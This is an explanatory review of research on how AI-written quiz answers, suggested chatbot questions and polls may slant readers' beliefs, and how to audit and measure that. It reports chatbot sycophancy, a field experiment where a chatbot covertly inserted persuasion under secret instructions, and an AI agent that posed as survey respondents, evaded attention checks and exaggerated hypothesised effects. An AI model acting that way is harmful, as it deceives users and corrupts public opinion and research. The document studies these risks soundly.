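A knowledge quiz has right and wrong answers, so it can leave people with a false belief. Suppose property tax in the town has risen by 12 per cent since 2015, and a quiz offers 12, 19, 27 and 40 per cent as possible answers. A reader who doesn't know picks 27 per cent because it sounds plausible. If the quiz doesn't then give the correct answer, the reader may later remember the figure and forget that it was a guess.

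In 2005, Henry Roediger and Elizabeth Marsh found that taking a multiple-choice test generally helped students on a later test without answer options. But the students also gave more of the earlier wrong options as answers, even when warned not to guess, and this happened more often when they had seen more wrong options. Quiz writers usually try to make wrong options plausible, which makes a quiz more challenging but probably also makes the wrong answers easier to believe.

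Feedback reduces the risk that a quiz will teach people its wrong options. In a 2008 experiment by Andrew Butler and Roediger, students who learned the correct answers after a multiple-choice test gave more right answers a week later, and fewer of the wrong options, than students who got no feedback. A news quiz that reveals each answer should therefore do more good than harm if its answers are right.

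If the software misreads the article and marks 27 per cent as correct, the feedback spreads the error to everyone who takes the quiz, including readers who correctly chose 12 per cent and are told they were wrong. Readers who were sure of the true figure might be especially likely to remember the false one. Brady Butterfield and Janet Metcalfe found in 2001 that people who received correct feedback were most likely to fix the mistakes they had been most confident about, apparently because the surprise held their attention. False feedback may work the same way, but that is an inference, and confident readers may also be the most likely to look the figure up.

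Anyone can check such an error against the council's records, so it is easier to prove than a slant in a poll. But correcting the answer the next day would help only later readers, unless the site also contacted those who had already taken the quiz.

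## Suggested questions in chatbots and search, and the answers they lead to

Unlike a quiz, which has a fixed set of answers, a chatbot writes a new answer whenever a reader clicks a suggested question. A button under the road tax article might read "Why is the council wasting money on the roads?", and clicking it sends those words to a language model. The question can influence the reader both by presupposing waste and by steering the model's reply. Readers who click a loaded question did not choose its wording, as they would if they typed it, and they may assume that the service picked a sensible question and read the reply as a neutral answer.

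A suggested question can lead a model to give a one-sided reply even if the model answers neutral questions fairly and the question contains nothing an editor would call false, so an auditor could easily miss the problem. Researchers have tested how wording changes models' answers much more thoroughly than how suggested questions affect readers.

### Political terms and premises

*Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) tested ten language models for ideological mimicry, in which a model's stated position moves towards the political position that the user's words imply. The tests covered ten disputed political topics in the United States, Britain and Australia. Seven of the models were open-weight, meaning that anyone can download them, and the other three were Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

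Some pairs of questions asked the same thing in rival political terms. One British pair asked about military aid in response to either "Russia's unprovoked invasion" or "Russia's special military operation", and also swapped "the Ukrainian government" for "the Kiev regime". Other pairs had opposing premises. One question asked how immigration takes jobs from American workers, and its counterpart asked how immigrants pay more in taxes than they receive in benefits. The models either rated a statement on a five-point scale or wrote up to 50 words, which three of the ten models then placed on the same scale. The effect is a simple difference:

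effect = average position after one side's wording − average position after the other side's wording

| Models | Effect of opposing terms, in points | Effect of opposing premises, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Seven open-weight models | 0.88 | 1.22 |
| Three closed models | about 0.4 | about 0.95 |
| All ten | 0.74 | 1.14 |

The figures for the closed models can be calculated from the other two rows. Opposing premises typically moved a model's answer by slightly more than one point on this scale, which is the distance between "agree" and "strongly agree".

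Changing the terms sometimes reversed the model's position, in 16.9 per cent of pairs for the open-weight models and 4.2 per cent for the closed ones. Among the closed models, GPT-6 Luna changed sides in 20.9 per cent of pairs when rating statements, while the other two did so in less than 1 per cent. Rival terms moved answers by 1.10 points on the war in Gaza but by only 0.28 on immigration.

These effects have several possible explanations. Rival terms can describe different things, as "welfare" and "assistance to the poor" do. The opposing premises were separate factual claims, so a model could accept one and reject the other based on the evidence without changing its position on any policy. A question that begins "How does immigration depress wages" is also a request for an explanation, and a model that gives one may just be following the request. Whatever the reason, someone who clicked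 a suggested question gets a one-sided reply.

Macmillan-Scott and colleagues also gave the models a sentence about the user before each question. Replies to self-described liberals and conservatives differed by 0.61 to 1.48 points, depending on the model, while race, sex, age and education had little effect. A chatbot that remembers a user's politics might therefore slant its replies even when the suggested question is neutral, but the study did not test how models behave when they infer someone's politics from earlier chats. It also ran the three closed models with reasoning turned off, and a model that reasons before replying might question a premise more often.

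### Questions that name a wrong answer

On disputed policies, it is hard to say whether a slanted reply is wrong. In *Framing QA*, Kim, Bean and colleagues (2026) used questions with correct answers, which experts in law, medicine and finance had checked. In one case, someone wants to sue a national chain whose local branch has closed, and asks whom to name in the claim. A neutral question asks which of four categories the problem belongs to (the correct one is "courts"), while a framed question asks whether it belongs to a particular category, such as "consumer".

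Nine open models chose the right category 55 to 62 per cent of the time after a neutral question. Accuracy rose to 70 to 90 per cent when the question named the right answer, and was 48 to 62 per cent when it named a wrong one. These figures are averages over several ways of framing the question. When the only change was to name a wrong option, accuracy fell as low as 27.5 per cent for the small Mistral 7B, but was 61 per cent for Llama 3.1 70B, the largest model tested. Larger models also did better within each family. Gemma 3's accuracy, for example, rose from 29 per cent in its smallest version to 48 per cent in its largest.

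Puzzlingly, the models did better when a neutral question included a reason pointing to a wrong answer (67 to 85 per cent correct) than when it included no reason. Perhaps the reasons contained useful clues about the case. This experiment does not support the idea that a misleading premise always does more harm than a leading question.

Kim and colleagues also report that no model answered every yes-or-no version of any case correctly. That was a strict test, because each case had about 63 versions on average and one mistake was enough to fail. A more serious weakness is that the models got only 52 to 61 per cent of individual yes-or-no questions right, when guessing would get about half. The models had to reply in a few words without reasoning first, and the study included no closed models. Current commercial chatbots probably resist wrong suggestions better, but this is an inference from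 the trend with model size.

### Questions compared with statements

Phrasing a view as a question can also make a model less likely to agree with it. *Ask Don't Tell* (Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK government's AI Security Institute, examined sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter users and agree with them too readily. The researchers started with 40 debatable yes-or-no questions, such as whether couples who share a mother tongue have stronger bonds. They rewrote each one in ten other ways, as plain statements, beliefs ("I believe that...") and convictions ("I am convinced that..."), both for and against. They gave the resulting 440 prompts to GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

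Two language models scored the replies for sycophancy from 0 to 15. Replies to questions scored close to zero, 24 percentage points lower than replies to the other forms. Messages phrased as convictions produced the most sycophancy. Telling a model to turn the user's statement into a question before answering reduced sycophancy more than telling it not to be sycophantic.

Half of the scores were 0 or 1, indicating little or no sycophancy. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored the replies, including some of their own. The prompts were about hobbies, relationships and health, not politics.

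Phrasing a prompt as a question reduces flattery, but a loaded question can still shift a chatbot's answer on a political topic. Dubois and colleagues compared open questions with assertions of the same claim, and their questions contained no loaded terms or accusations. In Macmillan-Scott and colleagues' written-answer test, both sides' prompts were questions, and the replies still changed with the wording. A suggested question that refers to the council's "mismanagement" could shift the answer in the same way.

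Small additions to a question can change how often a model agrees with the user. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, asked 106 models about 20 personal choices, such as whether Luna was the better name for a cat. In one version of the test, models were 27 percentage points more likely to agree with "Luna is the better choice, maybe?" than with the same sentence ending in "right?" Many newer models agreed less when the user added "right?" than when the user simply asked. But if the user said "I've settled on Luna" before asking, agreement rose in 105 of the 106 models, by an average of 24 points. The models could reply only "yes" or "no", and some of the "no" replies may have been refusals to choose.

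Parikh also found that the measured effect depended on which neutral question was used for comparison. The average effect of "right?" was −7 points compared with "Is Luna the better choice?" but −17 points compared with "Should I go with Luna?" Two auditors who compared the same suggested question with different neutral versions could therefore disagree about how much its wording mattered.

### Two suggested questions about the road tax

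In this hypothetical example, a news site's chatbot offers one of two questions under the article about the road tax. The last row of the table uses Macmillan-Scott and colleagues' comparison of loaded and neutral survey questions, in which loaded wording moved answers by an average of 0.74 points in one political direction and 0.23 in the other. Nobody knows which figure would be closer for a local tax, so the table gives a range.

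| | Neutral suggestion | Loaded suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Question | What are the arguments for and against the 2 per cent tax rise? | Why should families pay for the council's mismanagement of the roads? |
| Claim taken for granted | There are arguments on both sides | The council mismanaged the roads |
| Likely content of the reply | The state of the roads, the cost to households, and alternatives such as borrowing | Reasons why families might object, with the case for repairs near the end or missing |
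| Position of the reply, from 1 (against the tax) to 5 (for it) | 3.0 | 2.3 to 2.8 |

Every sentence in the reply to the loaded question could be accurate. Families may well have good reasons to object, and the model would only be listing them. But the reader would not see the reply to the neutral question, so they would have no way to notice what the first reply left out.

An answer from a more careful model might begin with the fact that the article contains no evidence of mismanagement. The loaded question could then leave the reader better informed than a neutral one that never raised the matter. But if the answer treats the premise as true, the next suggested questions may build on it, such as "How much money has the council wasted?" Macmillan-Scott and colleagues tested single questions, so they did not measure whether a slant grows over a conversation.

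A different risk with questions of fact is that they can suggest a wrong answer. If engineers have found that frost damaged the high street, a button reading "Did poor workmanship damage the high street?" does this. Judging by Kim and colleagues' results, a small model would be more likely to give that wrong answer than if the button had asked what caused the damage.

### Experiments on people who use AI text

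A slanted reply changes opinion only if readers absorb it. One of the closest tests of this used autocomplete, which offers to finish people's sentences as they write. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 2,582 people in total. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes how the experiments worked.

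In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote a short essay on standardised tests in education. Some wrote without help. Others had a writing assistant that offered suggestions of about 24 words, all favouring the tests, which they could insert by pressing a key. A third group read a list of the same arguments before writing. On a five-point scale, people with the assistant ended up nearly half a point more favourable to the tests than those who wrote alone. The list had less effect, so the influence seems to have come partly from working the arguments into an essay. About 30 per cent of those with the assistant accepted none of its suggestions, and their opinions also leaned towards the tests. This comparison is weaker evidence, because these people chose to ignore the suggestions and may have differed from the rest to begin with.

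The second experiment recorded the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting by people with criminal convictions, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The opinions of people who wrote with the assistant moved towards its position, while those of people who wrote without it did not. Warning people about the slant, before or after they wrote, made no difference. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, about three-quarters of those who used the assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced". Readers might trust a suggested question in the same way.

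Perceived neutrality probably matters more when a chatbot argues openly. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* describes an experiment in which ChatGPT had three replies to talk people out of a misconception about economics. It was less persuasive when people thought it was politically biased. In the essay experiments, by contrast, people worked the slanted sentences into their own arguments, which may be why the warnings failed.

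The essay experiments did not directly test suggested questions. The suggestions were claims, such as that the death penalty violates the American constitution, and people had to write a whole essay defending a position. Clicking a suggested question takes a second and doesn't commit the reader to a position, but it brings up a full reply, which may contain more arguments than any autocomplete phrase.

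In a Yale University experiment, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026), *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, had 1,912 Americans read accurate summaries of the 1919 Seattle general strike and the 1968 student protests that led to departments of ethnic studies. The summaries came either from Wikipedia or from GPT-4o, which wrote default, liberal and conservative versions. Participants then gave their opinions on related issues, such as when strikes are appropriate, on a five-point scale where 5 is the most liberal.

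| Summary | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia, in SD |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | +0.14 |
| GPT-4o, liberal | 3.67 | +0.28 |
| GPT-4o, conservative | 3.36 | −0.13 |

The liberal and conservative summaries left readers about 0.4 standard deviations apart, although both were factually accurate. The liberal version moved readers of every political outlook, while the conservative version had a clear effect only on conservatives. The default version's effect is less certain because it appeared in the whole sample but not among liberals, moderates or conservatives separately, and a further analysis moderately supported there being no effect within those groups.

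Nobody in the Yale experiment asked a question or chose what to read, and the slant came from instructions to the model, not from a question's wording. People also gave their opinions straight after reading. If a slanted reply to a suggested question had a similar effect, the average effect on everyone who saw the button would be much smaller:

average effect = share of readers who click × effect on those who click

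If 15 per cent of readers click, the lower of Taboola's figures for personalised prompts, and the effect on those readers is 0.28 SD, the average effect across all readers is about 0.04 SD. This estimate leaves out any effect of the question on people who read it without clicking, and it assumes that those who click are as open to influence as the Yale participants. Readers who click a question about waste may already believe that the council wastes money, so the reply would change their views less.

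*AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026) reports an experiment closer to the way people use AI search. Participants got search answers about ranked-choice voting, in which voters put candidates in order of preference. The answers favoured or opposed the system, in either a neutral or a flattering tone. The slant strongly affected participants' attitudes, and flattery had a smaller effect. People who already knew about ranked-choice voting were less affected, which suggests that answers about an obscure local tax could have more influence than answers about a familiar national issue. The researchers set the slant themselves, so the experiment does not show that a suggested question would have produced it.

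The closest work to a direct test predates today's chatbots. In *The Search Suggestion Effect (SSE)*, Epstein, Mohr and Martinez (2018) ran randomised experiments on the phrases a search engine offers as someone types. They concluded that these suggestions can dramatically shift opinions and voting preferences without people's awareness. This was a conference paper from the authors' own institute, and such a strong claim needs replication by others. Search suggestions are usually phrases rather than questions, and they lead to a list of pages by many writers, whereas a chatbot's suggestion leads to a single reply. None of these experiments gave one group a neutral suggested question and another a loaded one, let the model answer, and then measured what both groups believed.

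Clicks on suggested questions could change how public opinion appears, even if the questions persuade no one. A publisher that lists its readers' most popular questions might put "Why is the council wasting money?" at the top. A councillor would take this as a sign of what worries the town, although software wrote the question and readers only clicked on it.

### Questions that advertisers pay for

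Some companies have sold suggested questions as advertising. Perplexity, an AI search company, introduced sponsored follow-up questions in the United States in November 2024, and its first advertisers included the job site Indeed and the grocery chain Whole Foods. It labelled the questions as sponsored and promised that its own software would write the answers and that advertisers would not write or edit them. By early 2026 Perplexity had phased out its advertising because it was concerned that ads would make users doubt the answers.

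The promise about answers offered less protection than it might seem to. An advertiser does not need to write the reply if the question already names its product or assumes a benefit, because the studies of political wording suggest that the model will often adopt the question's framing. Perplexity's advertisers were promoting brands, but a campaign group could use the same method by sponsoring a question about the road tax.

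Clearly labelling a sponsored question might weaken its effect, as naming a trade group did in Williams, Fitzsimons and Block's experiment on flossing and fatty food. If readers react the same way to sponsored questions, an unlabelled question that software wrote to attract clicks could influence them more than one an advertiser openly paid for.

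## How the influence could be measured

Measuring the influence of machine-generated questions takes two kinds of study, because a question can be heavily slanted without changing anyone's mind, or look fair and still make a settled matter seem open. Researchers can audit the questions to find out whether a system has a slant, and run experiments with readers to find out whether slanted questions change what they believe.

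### Collecting questions on matched topics

An auditor could start with pairs of articles that differ only in what the council proposes. In one article, it plans to raise property tax by 2 per cent and repair the roads. In the other, it plans to cut the tax by 2 per cent and postpone the repairs. Both articles are the same length and quote the same number of residents on each side. If the system writes more hostile questions about the rise than about the cut, the difference cannot come from one-sided source material.

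The auditor should run each article through the system many times, because a language model may write a different question each time. The auditor should also collect questions from the page that readers see instead of asking the underlying model for polls, because the published questions have already passed through any filters and click-based selection. A model may also adjust its output to whoever seems to be asking. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) describes this problem in models' political answers. It compared replies to the same survey items with no introduction, with one from "a progressive Democrat" and with one from "a conservative Republican". Extending this result to question-writing is an inference.

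Next, the auditor mixes the machine-generated questions with human-written ones and removes all labels, because the coders' opinions of AI could affect their ratings. Several coders then judge whether each question takes a disputed claim for granted, uses loaded terms or leaves out a reasonable answer. They need to see the article, because a premise is unfair only if the article fails to support it.

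Bias in the choice of topics has to be measured separately, because it can't be detected from any single question. Other coders could list the issues each article raises, and the auditor could compare that list with the topics the system asked about. If the council's competence accounts for a fifth of the issues in the articles but half of the questions, the choice of topics is biased, even if every question is fairly worded.

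Coders need narrow definitions. Metheney and Yehle sorted ChatGPT's comments with a codebook whose categories for unfair presumptions, leading wording and answer options would suit an audit. But they defined "vague term or phrase" so broadly that it applied to 98 per cent of the sets of comments, and they could draw no conclusions from that category. An audit that counted every emotive word as loaded would have the same problem.

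### A simple slant score

For each of the three features, a coder could give −1 if it favours lower taxes, +1 if it favours higher taxes and 0 if it favours neither. The question's score is the average:

slant of a question = (premises + terms + options) ÷ 3

| Question and answer options | Premises | Terms | Options | Slant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do you support or oppose the proposed 2 per cent rise in property tax to pay for road repairs? (Support / Oppose / Not sure) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
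| Should the council raise property tax by 2 per cent? (Yes / No, cut other spending / No, leave the roads as they are) | 0 | 0 | −1 | −0.33 |
| Should struggling families pay for the council's mismanagement of our roads? (Yes, they should pay / No, cut the waste first) | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Suppose a system writes 100 questions about the tax rise, with an average score of −0.22, and 100 about the tax cut, with an average of +0.08. The matched articles make it possible to separate two habits:

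political slant = (−0.22 + 0.08) ÷ 2 = −0.07

hostility to whatever the council proposes = (0.22 + 0.08) ÷ 2 = 0.15

This system leans slightly towards lower taxes, but it has a stronger tendency to attack any proposal. An audit that used only articles about tax rises would have reported a political slant of −0.22, about three times the estimate of −0.07. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.4, the average of 200 questions has a margin of error of about 0.06 either way, so that estimate is only just distinguishable from zero.

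A system that wrote equal numbers of questions loaded in each direction would average zero, so the auditor should also report the average size of the scores, ignoring their signs. The score gives a missing option as much weight as an outright accusation, which is convenient but not based on evidence. It also counts every question equally, although readers may see some far more often than others. In the earlier example of selection by clicks, a site with one neutral and one fully loaded poll would score −0.5 if each poll counted once, but −0.92 if the polls were weighted by how often they were displayed on the seventh day.

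### Agreement between coders

If coders often disagree, a slant score reflects who did the coding as well as what the system wrote. The share of questions on which two coders agree is a poor measure of this, because they would sometimes agree by chance. Cohen's kappa allows for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two coders agree on 90 of 100 questions, and each finds loaded terms in 10. They would agree on 82 by chance (0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82), so kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. If each had found loaded terms in 50 questions, chance agreement would be 50 per cent, and the same 90 agreements would give a kappa of 0.8. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) reports low kappas of this kind for two AI judges that seldom disagreed but gave nearly every answer about Nazism the same label. An audit should publish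 raw agreement and kappa for each feature.

Slant is hard to code consistently. In *Can RAG-Based QA Stay Neutral?* (2026), people used a manual with nine categories of bias to label individual facts from political news as biased or neutral. On the 430 facts with five clear judgements, their agreement was still only moderate, at 0.46 on a version of kappa.

Training may help raters agree. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) describes how Forum AI, an evaluation company, recruits experts with varied political and professional backgrounds and has them practise on cases it has already scored. When experts disagree, a senior colleague decides, and if they disagree repeatedly, the company rewrites the definition. When judging whether AI answers about news were neutral, its experts reached 0.72 on another measure of agreement, Krippendorff's alpha, above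 the 0.67 that Krippendorff suggested as the minimum for even tentative conclusions. The two studies used different measures and materials, so training may not explain the whole gap, and Forum AI has an interest in showing that its method works.

### Slant as a comparison between two questions

Coders measure slant against their own idea of neutrality. Kaufman (2018), in *An Automated Method to Estimate Survey Question Bias*, argues that politics has no neutral position and therefore no unbiased question. On this view, researchers can measure only how one question's answers differ from another's:

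relative slant = average answer to question A − average answer to question B

As in any split-ballot experiment, each question goes to a different randomly chosen group. Asking each person both questions would work less well, because the first question would affect the answer to the second and shrink the gap between the answers.

This method is expensive because distinguishing as few as five questions can take several thousand respondents. Kaufman therefore built a program that estimates partisan framing from words alone. It was trained on more than 8 million speeches and press releases by members of the United States Congress, and scored each word by the voting records of the politicians who used it. Scores are negative for words that Democrats favour and positive for words that Republicans favour.

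One question in Kaufman's paper asks about giving undocumented immigrants a legal way to become citizens. "Undocumented" scores −0.210 and "immigrant" −0.117, while "way" scores +0.101 and "become" +0.118. The whole question scores −0.214, which counts as strongly liberal. That is lower than the score of any single word, so it cannot be a plain average of the word scores, probably because the method also rescales its results.

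Kaufman tested the program on 11 questions about guns, medical marijuana and refugees. Most differed only in a short framing phrase, such as "Despite the high unemployment rate". About 1,000 people answered randomly chosen versions, and their answers determined the questions' true ranking, from most liberal to most conservative. Twelve political scientists and opinion researchers tried to predict that ranking. Kaufman reports that the program's ranking correlated with the true one at 0.69, and the experts' combined ranking at −0.16. The ranks printed in the paper give lower correlations, about 0.36 and −0.28, but the program did better on either calculation.

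The experts also hardly agreed with one another, with average correlations close to zero on all three subjects. People can agree that a phrase is loaded and still be wrong about how it changes answers, so an audit that relies on coders describes questions without measuring their effects.

When Kaufman applied the program to 430,929 survey questions, it scored those about Barack Obama as steadily more conservative from 2008, while scores for those about the economy changed little. But words from subjects that Republicans discuss more often score as Republican whichever way the question leans, which is another reason to compare questions on matched topics. A word's leaning may also depend on its context, as "free" may be liberal in "free healthcare" and conservative in "free trade". Because the program counts words and pairs of words, it would probably also miss the difference between asking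 whether the council mismanaged the roads and assuming that it did. Kaufman recommends using it to narrow down a list of questions before testing them on people.

### An experiment with three groups of readers

To find out whether slanted questions influence people, a news site could show the same article about the road tax to three randomly assigned groups. One group would see the loaded poll below the article, another the neutral poll, and the third no poll. The site should hide the vote totals from everyone, because seeing how others voted could also influence people.

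| Comparison | What differs between the groups | Effect it isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Loaded poll and neutral poll | The wording and answer options | Slant |
| Neutral poll and no poll | Whether readers were asked about the tax | Being asked |
| Loaded poll and no poll | Both | Publishing the loaded poll |

The loaded poll's total effect is the sum of the effect of its slant and the effect of asking the question at all. Suppose readers later rate the council's care of the roads from 0 to 10, and the averages are 5.0 with no poll, 4.9 with the neutral poll and 4.5 with the loaded one. The loaded poll lowered the rating by 0.5 points, 0.4 from its slant and 0.1 from asking about the tax at all. Without the neutral group, researchers would attribute the full 0.5 to the slant.

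The group that sees no poll matters most for measuring how open to dispute readers think an issue is. If both polls made the council's competence seem equally open to dispute, comparing them would show no effect, even though each had changed how readers saw the matter.

Researchers should compare everyone assigned to each group, including people who ignored the poll, because the wording affects who votes. Even then, they cannot tell how much of any effect came from the loaded poll's accusation of mismanagement and how much came from its missing "Not sure" option. To find out, they would need extra groups in which only one of the two changed.

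### Separate questions for measuring the effects

Votes in the polls cannot serve as the outcome, since the groups answered different questions and one group answered none. Everyone needs the same survey, in wording that matches neither poll. If the survey repeated the neutral poll, the people who had voted in it might simply repeat their answer. Suitable questions could look like this:

| Outcome | Possible question |
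|---|---|
| Belief | How well or badly does the council look after the town's roads? |
| Perceived openness | Could well-informed people reasonably disagree about how well the council looks after the roads, or is the answer clear? |
| Importance | How important to you are schools, roads, housing, policing and the council's finances? |
| Beliefs about others' views | Out of every 100 adults in the town, how many do you think support the tax rise? |

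The first two questions need a "Don't know" option. The question about disagreement should come last, because asking it may suggest that there is a dispute. Adding questions on other local subjects or sending the invitation from a university instead of the news site would make the survey's connection with the poll less obvious.

One survey should take place on the day people read the article and another several weeks later. Austin and colleagues' AI interview experiment measured changes only within minutes. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) had a chatbot argue that undocumented immigrants should be eligible for reduced college fees. Support on related questions rose by 0.36 points on a five-point scale immediately afterwards and was still 0.21 points higher after five weeks. That study tested open persuasion,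 and a poll may have a smaller lasting effect.

Only a gap in belief that lasted until the second survey would be good evidence that people's opinions had changed. A gap found only in their estimates of other people's views would suggest that their impression of public opinion had changed.

### A field experiment on covert persuasion

No experiment described here has tested machine-written polls in this way, but a recent study gives an idea of how large a subtle influence might be. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, November 2026) reports a field experiment with 3,160 registered voters from three American states. Participants used a custom-built chatbot for four weeks before the researchers randomly assigned them to groups.

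For the next eight weeks, 1,422 of them used a version of the chatbot with secret instructions about universal basic income, a policy of regular cash payments to everyone. Whenever it would fit naturally into a conversation, the chatbot was to add a sentence or two against the user's existing view of the policy. The other participants used an ordinary version, and 632 of these had one openly persuasive conversation about the policy at the end.

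| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One openly persuasive conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift towards the chatbot's side | 0.034 SD | 0.36 SD |
| 95 per cent interval | 0.00 to 0.07 | 0.31 to 0.41 |
| Shift in support on a yes-or-no version | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

The covert effect was about a tenth the size of the other, and it was only just statistically significant under the one-sided test the researchers had planned. The effect was small partly because the chatbot seldom had a chance to bring up basic income. It did so in about 3.4 per cent of conversations, and four in ten people in the covert group never encountered the subject.

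The rarity of persuasive conversations does not fully explain the small effect. Assignment to the covert group raised the share of people who had at least one such conversation by 51 percentage points. If the instructions affected only those people, the effect on them was 0.034 ÷ 0.51, or just under 0.07 SD, still far below 0.36. People whose earlier chats suggested more openings for the subject had 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as those with few openings, but their views did not shift more. The covert messages were also brief, with a median of 54 words naming the policy, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

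The result suggests that experiments in which everyone must read a persuasive message overstate the effect of a passing remark in daily life. A poll question is even shorter, so its effect is probably small. It could be larger, though, because a poll appears to everyone who scrolls down the page, whether or not the subject would have come up naturally, and it may be about something on which readers have no settled view, such as a local tax.

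Velez and colleagues tested the effect of claims made by a chatbot, not of polls or questions. They measured attitudes to one policy, but not whether people saw it as an open matter or what they thought others believed. In the last weeks of the experiment, the home page offered conversation starters on economic topics to create more openings. All the groups had the same starters, so the study cannot show their effect.

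It also doesn't show how long either effect lasts, because the researchers cancelled a survey planned for four weeks later when the covert effect was so small. An earlier pilot with the same pool of participants followed people for longer. For nine days, whenever social media's effects on mental health came up, the chatbot either praised them or gave a balanced account. People given the favourable version were 0.17 SD more positive at the time and 0.10 SD more positive three weeks later. By about nine weeks the difference was only 0.03 SD, which could be due to chance. A single follow-up after three weeks would have missed about half of that decline.

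### How many readers an experiment needs

The size of the effect determines how many people an experiment needs. When answers are measured in standard deviations, the difference between two groups of n people has a standard error of √(2 ÷ n). The usual threshold for statistical significance is 1.96 standard errors, and an 80 per cent chance of passing it requires another 0.84. Setting the effect, d, equal to 2.8 standard errors and rearranging gives:

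n per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

For an effect of 0.36 SD, the formula gives 15.68 ÷ 0.1296, or about 121 people per group. For 0.034 SD, it gives 15.68 ÷ 0.001156, or about 13,600. The formula divides by the square of the effect, so detecting an effect a tenth of the size takes roughly a hundred times as many people.

Asking people for their views before the experiment can reduce these numbers. Much of the variation in answers comes from long-standing differences between people, and researchers can subtract the part that an earlier answer predicts. If the earlier and later answers correlate at r, the required number is multiplied by 1 − r²:

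| True effect | People per group, no earlier measure | People per group, r = 0.5 | People per group, r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.36 SD | 121 | 91 | 23 |
| 0.1 SD | 1,568 | 1,176 | 298 |
| 0.034 SD | about 13,600 | about 10,200 | about 2,600 |

Using earlier measures made the covert persuasion experiment much more precise. With 2,566 people in the final comparison, its standard error would have been about 0.040 SD without them. The reported figure is 0.018, which implies a correlation of about 0.9 between the earlier and final measures. Even so, with fewer than 1,500 people in each group, the experiment had only about an even chance of detecting a true effect of 0.034 SD in a two-sided test.

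A poll experiment would be unlikely to find as strong a correlation between earlier and later answers. Velez and colleagues asked people about basic income up to six times before the chatbot began to argue. The answer to a single earlier question about an unfamiliar local tax would predict later answers much less well, given how often people in Zaller and Feldman's panels changed their answers.

Some participants also drop out. Of the 5,198 people in the immigration experiment by Chen and colleagues, 3,412 answered the survey five weeks later. At that rate, a study that needs 2,600 people per group at the end must start with nearly 4,000 in each, or almost 12,000 across three groups.

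A study with three comparisons, four outcomes and two surveys involves 24 tests. Even if the polls had no effect, about one test would pass the usual 5% significance threshold by chance. Researchers should name their main comparison and outcome in advance and treat the others as exploratory.

### Guessing the purpose and learning from the survey

Participants who work out what a study is testing may give the answers they think the researchers want, or resist what they see as manipulation. Human participants may do this less than researchers fear. In 2019, Jonathan Mummolo and Erik Peterson repeated several survey experiments and found that telling some people what the researchers expected to find made little difference to the results. A poll in its usual place below an article would attract less suspicion than the same poll in a laboratory study. Researchers can also ask people at the end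 what they thought the study was about, and check whether those who guessed correctly answered differently.

A harder problem is that the first survey asks even the group with no poll about the council. By the later survey, four weeks on, everyone has answered at least one question on the subject, and that alone may have shrunk the difference between the groups. To check, researchers could randomly choose half of each group to skip the first survey and answer only the later one.

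The same difficulty applies to questions asked before the experiment, which reduce the sample size needed but also draw attention to the subject. Velez and colleagues asked every group about basic income nearly every week. This treated the groups equally, but the small effect they found may apply mainly to people whom regular surveys have prompted to think about the policy. Researchers could ask the earlier questions weeks in advance, mix them with many others, or again omit them for a random part of the sample.

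### Respondents that are not people

A survey can't measure what readers believe if software fills it in. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI agent that took on an invented identity, remembered its earlier answers and typed with plausible mistakes. It passed 99.8 per cent of 6,000 attention checks. Westwood calculated that between 10 and 52 such respondents could have changed which candidate was ahead in seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 American presidential campaign.

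For an experiment on polls, the more worrying finding is that the agent could guess a study's purpose. When it took part in an existing experiment on military strikes, it identified the hypothesis more than 84 per cent of the time and gave answers that exaggerated the effect. A few such respondents could swamp a small true effect. Suppose the loaded poll shifts human readers by 0.034 SD, but 5 per cent of the sample are AI agents that shift by 0.5 SD because they have guessed what the researchers expect:

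measured effect = 0.95 × 0.034 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.057 SD

The result would be about 70 per cent too large, and nothing in the answers would look obviously wrong.

Researchers disagree about how common such agents are. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that completing one survey is much easier than staying in a panel that tracks accounts and devices over time. The journal that published Westwood's article rejected their reply. One of them works for Prolific, a company that supplies survey participants, and another used to advise it.

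*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on this point. The researchers ran a survey with AI detection tests on seven online platforms and checked the tests on 211 people who took the survey in person. The five best tests flagged 2.4 per cent of the in-person respondents, 6 per cent of respondents on Prolific and 41 per cent on the worst platform. Some of the flagged respondents may have been people who pasted in text or looked up answers. An agent whose designer knew all the tests escaped detection, but it took almost three times as long as a person and cost more to run than the survey paid.

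The flagged respondents also changed a result. On the worst platform, the average rating of how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys was 2.33, compared with 0.86 among people surveyed in person. Removing the flagged respondents lowered that platform's average to 1.22, and the remaining difference from the in-person average could be due to chance.

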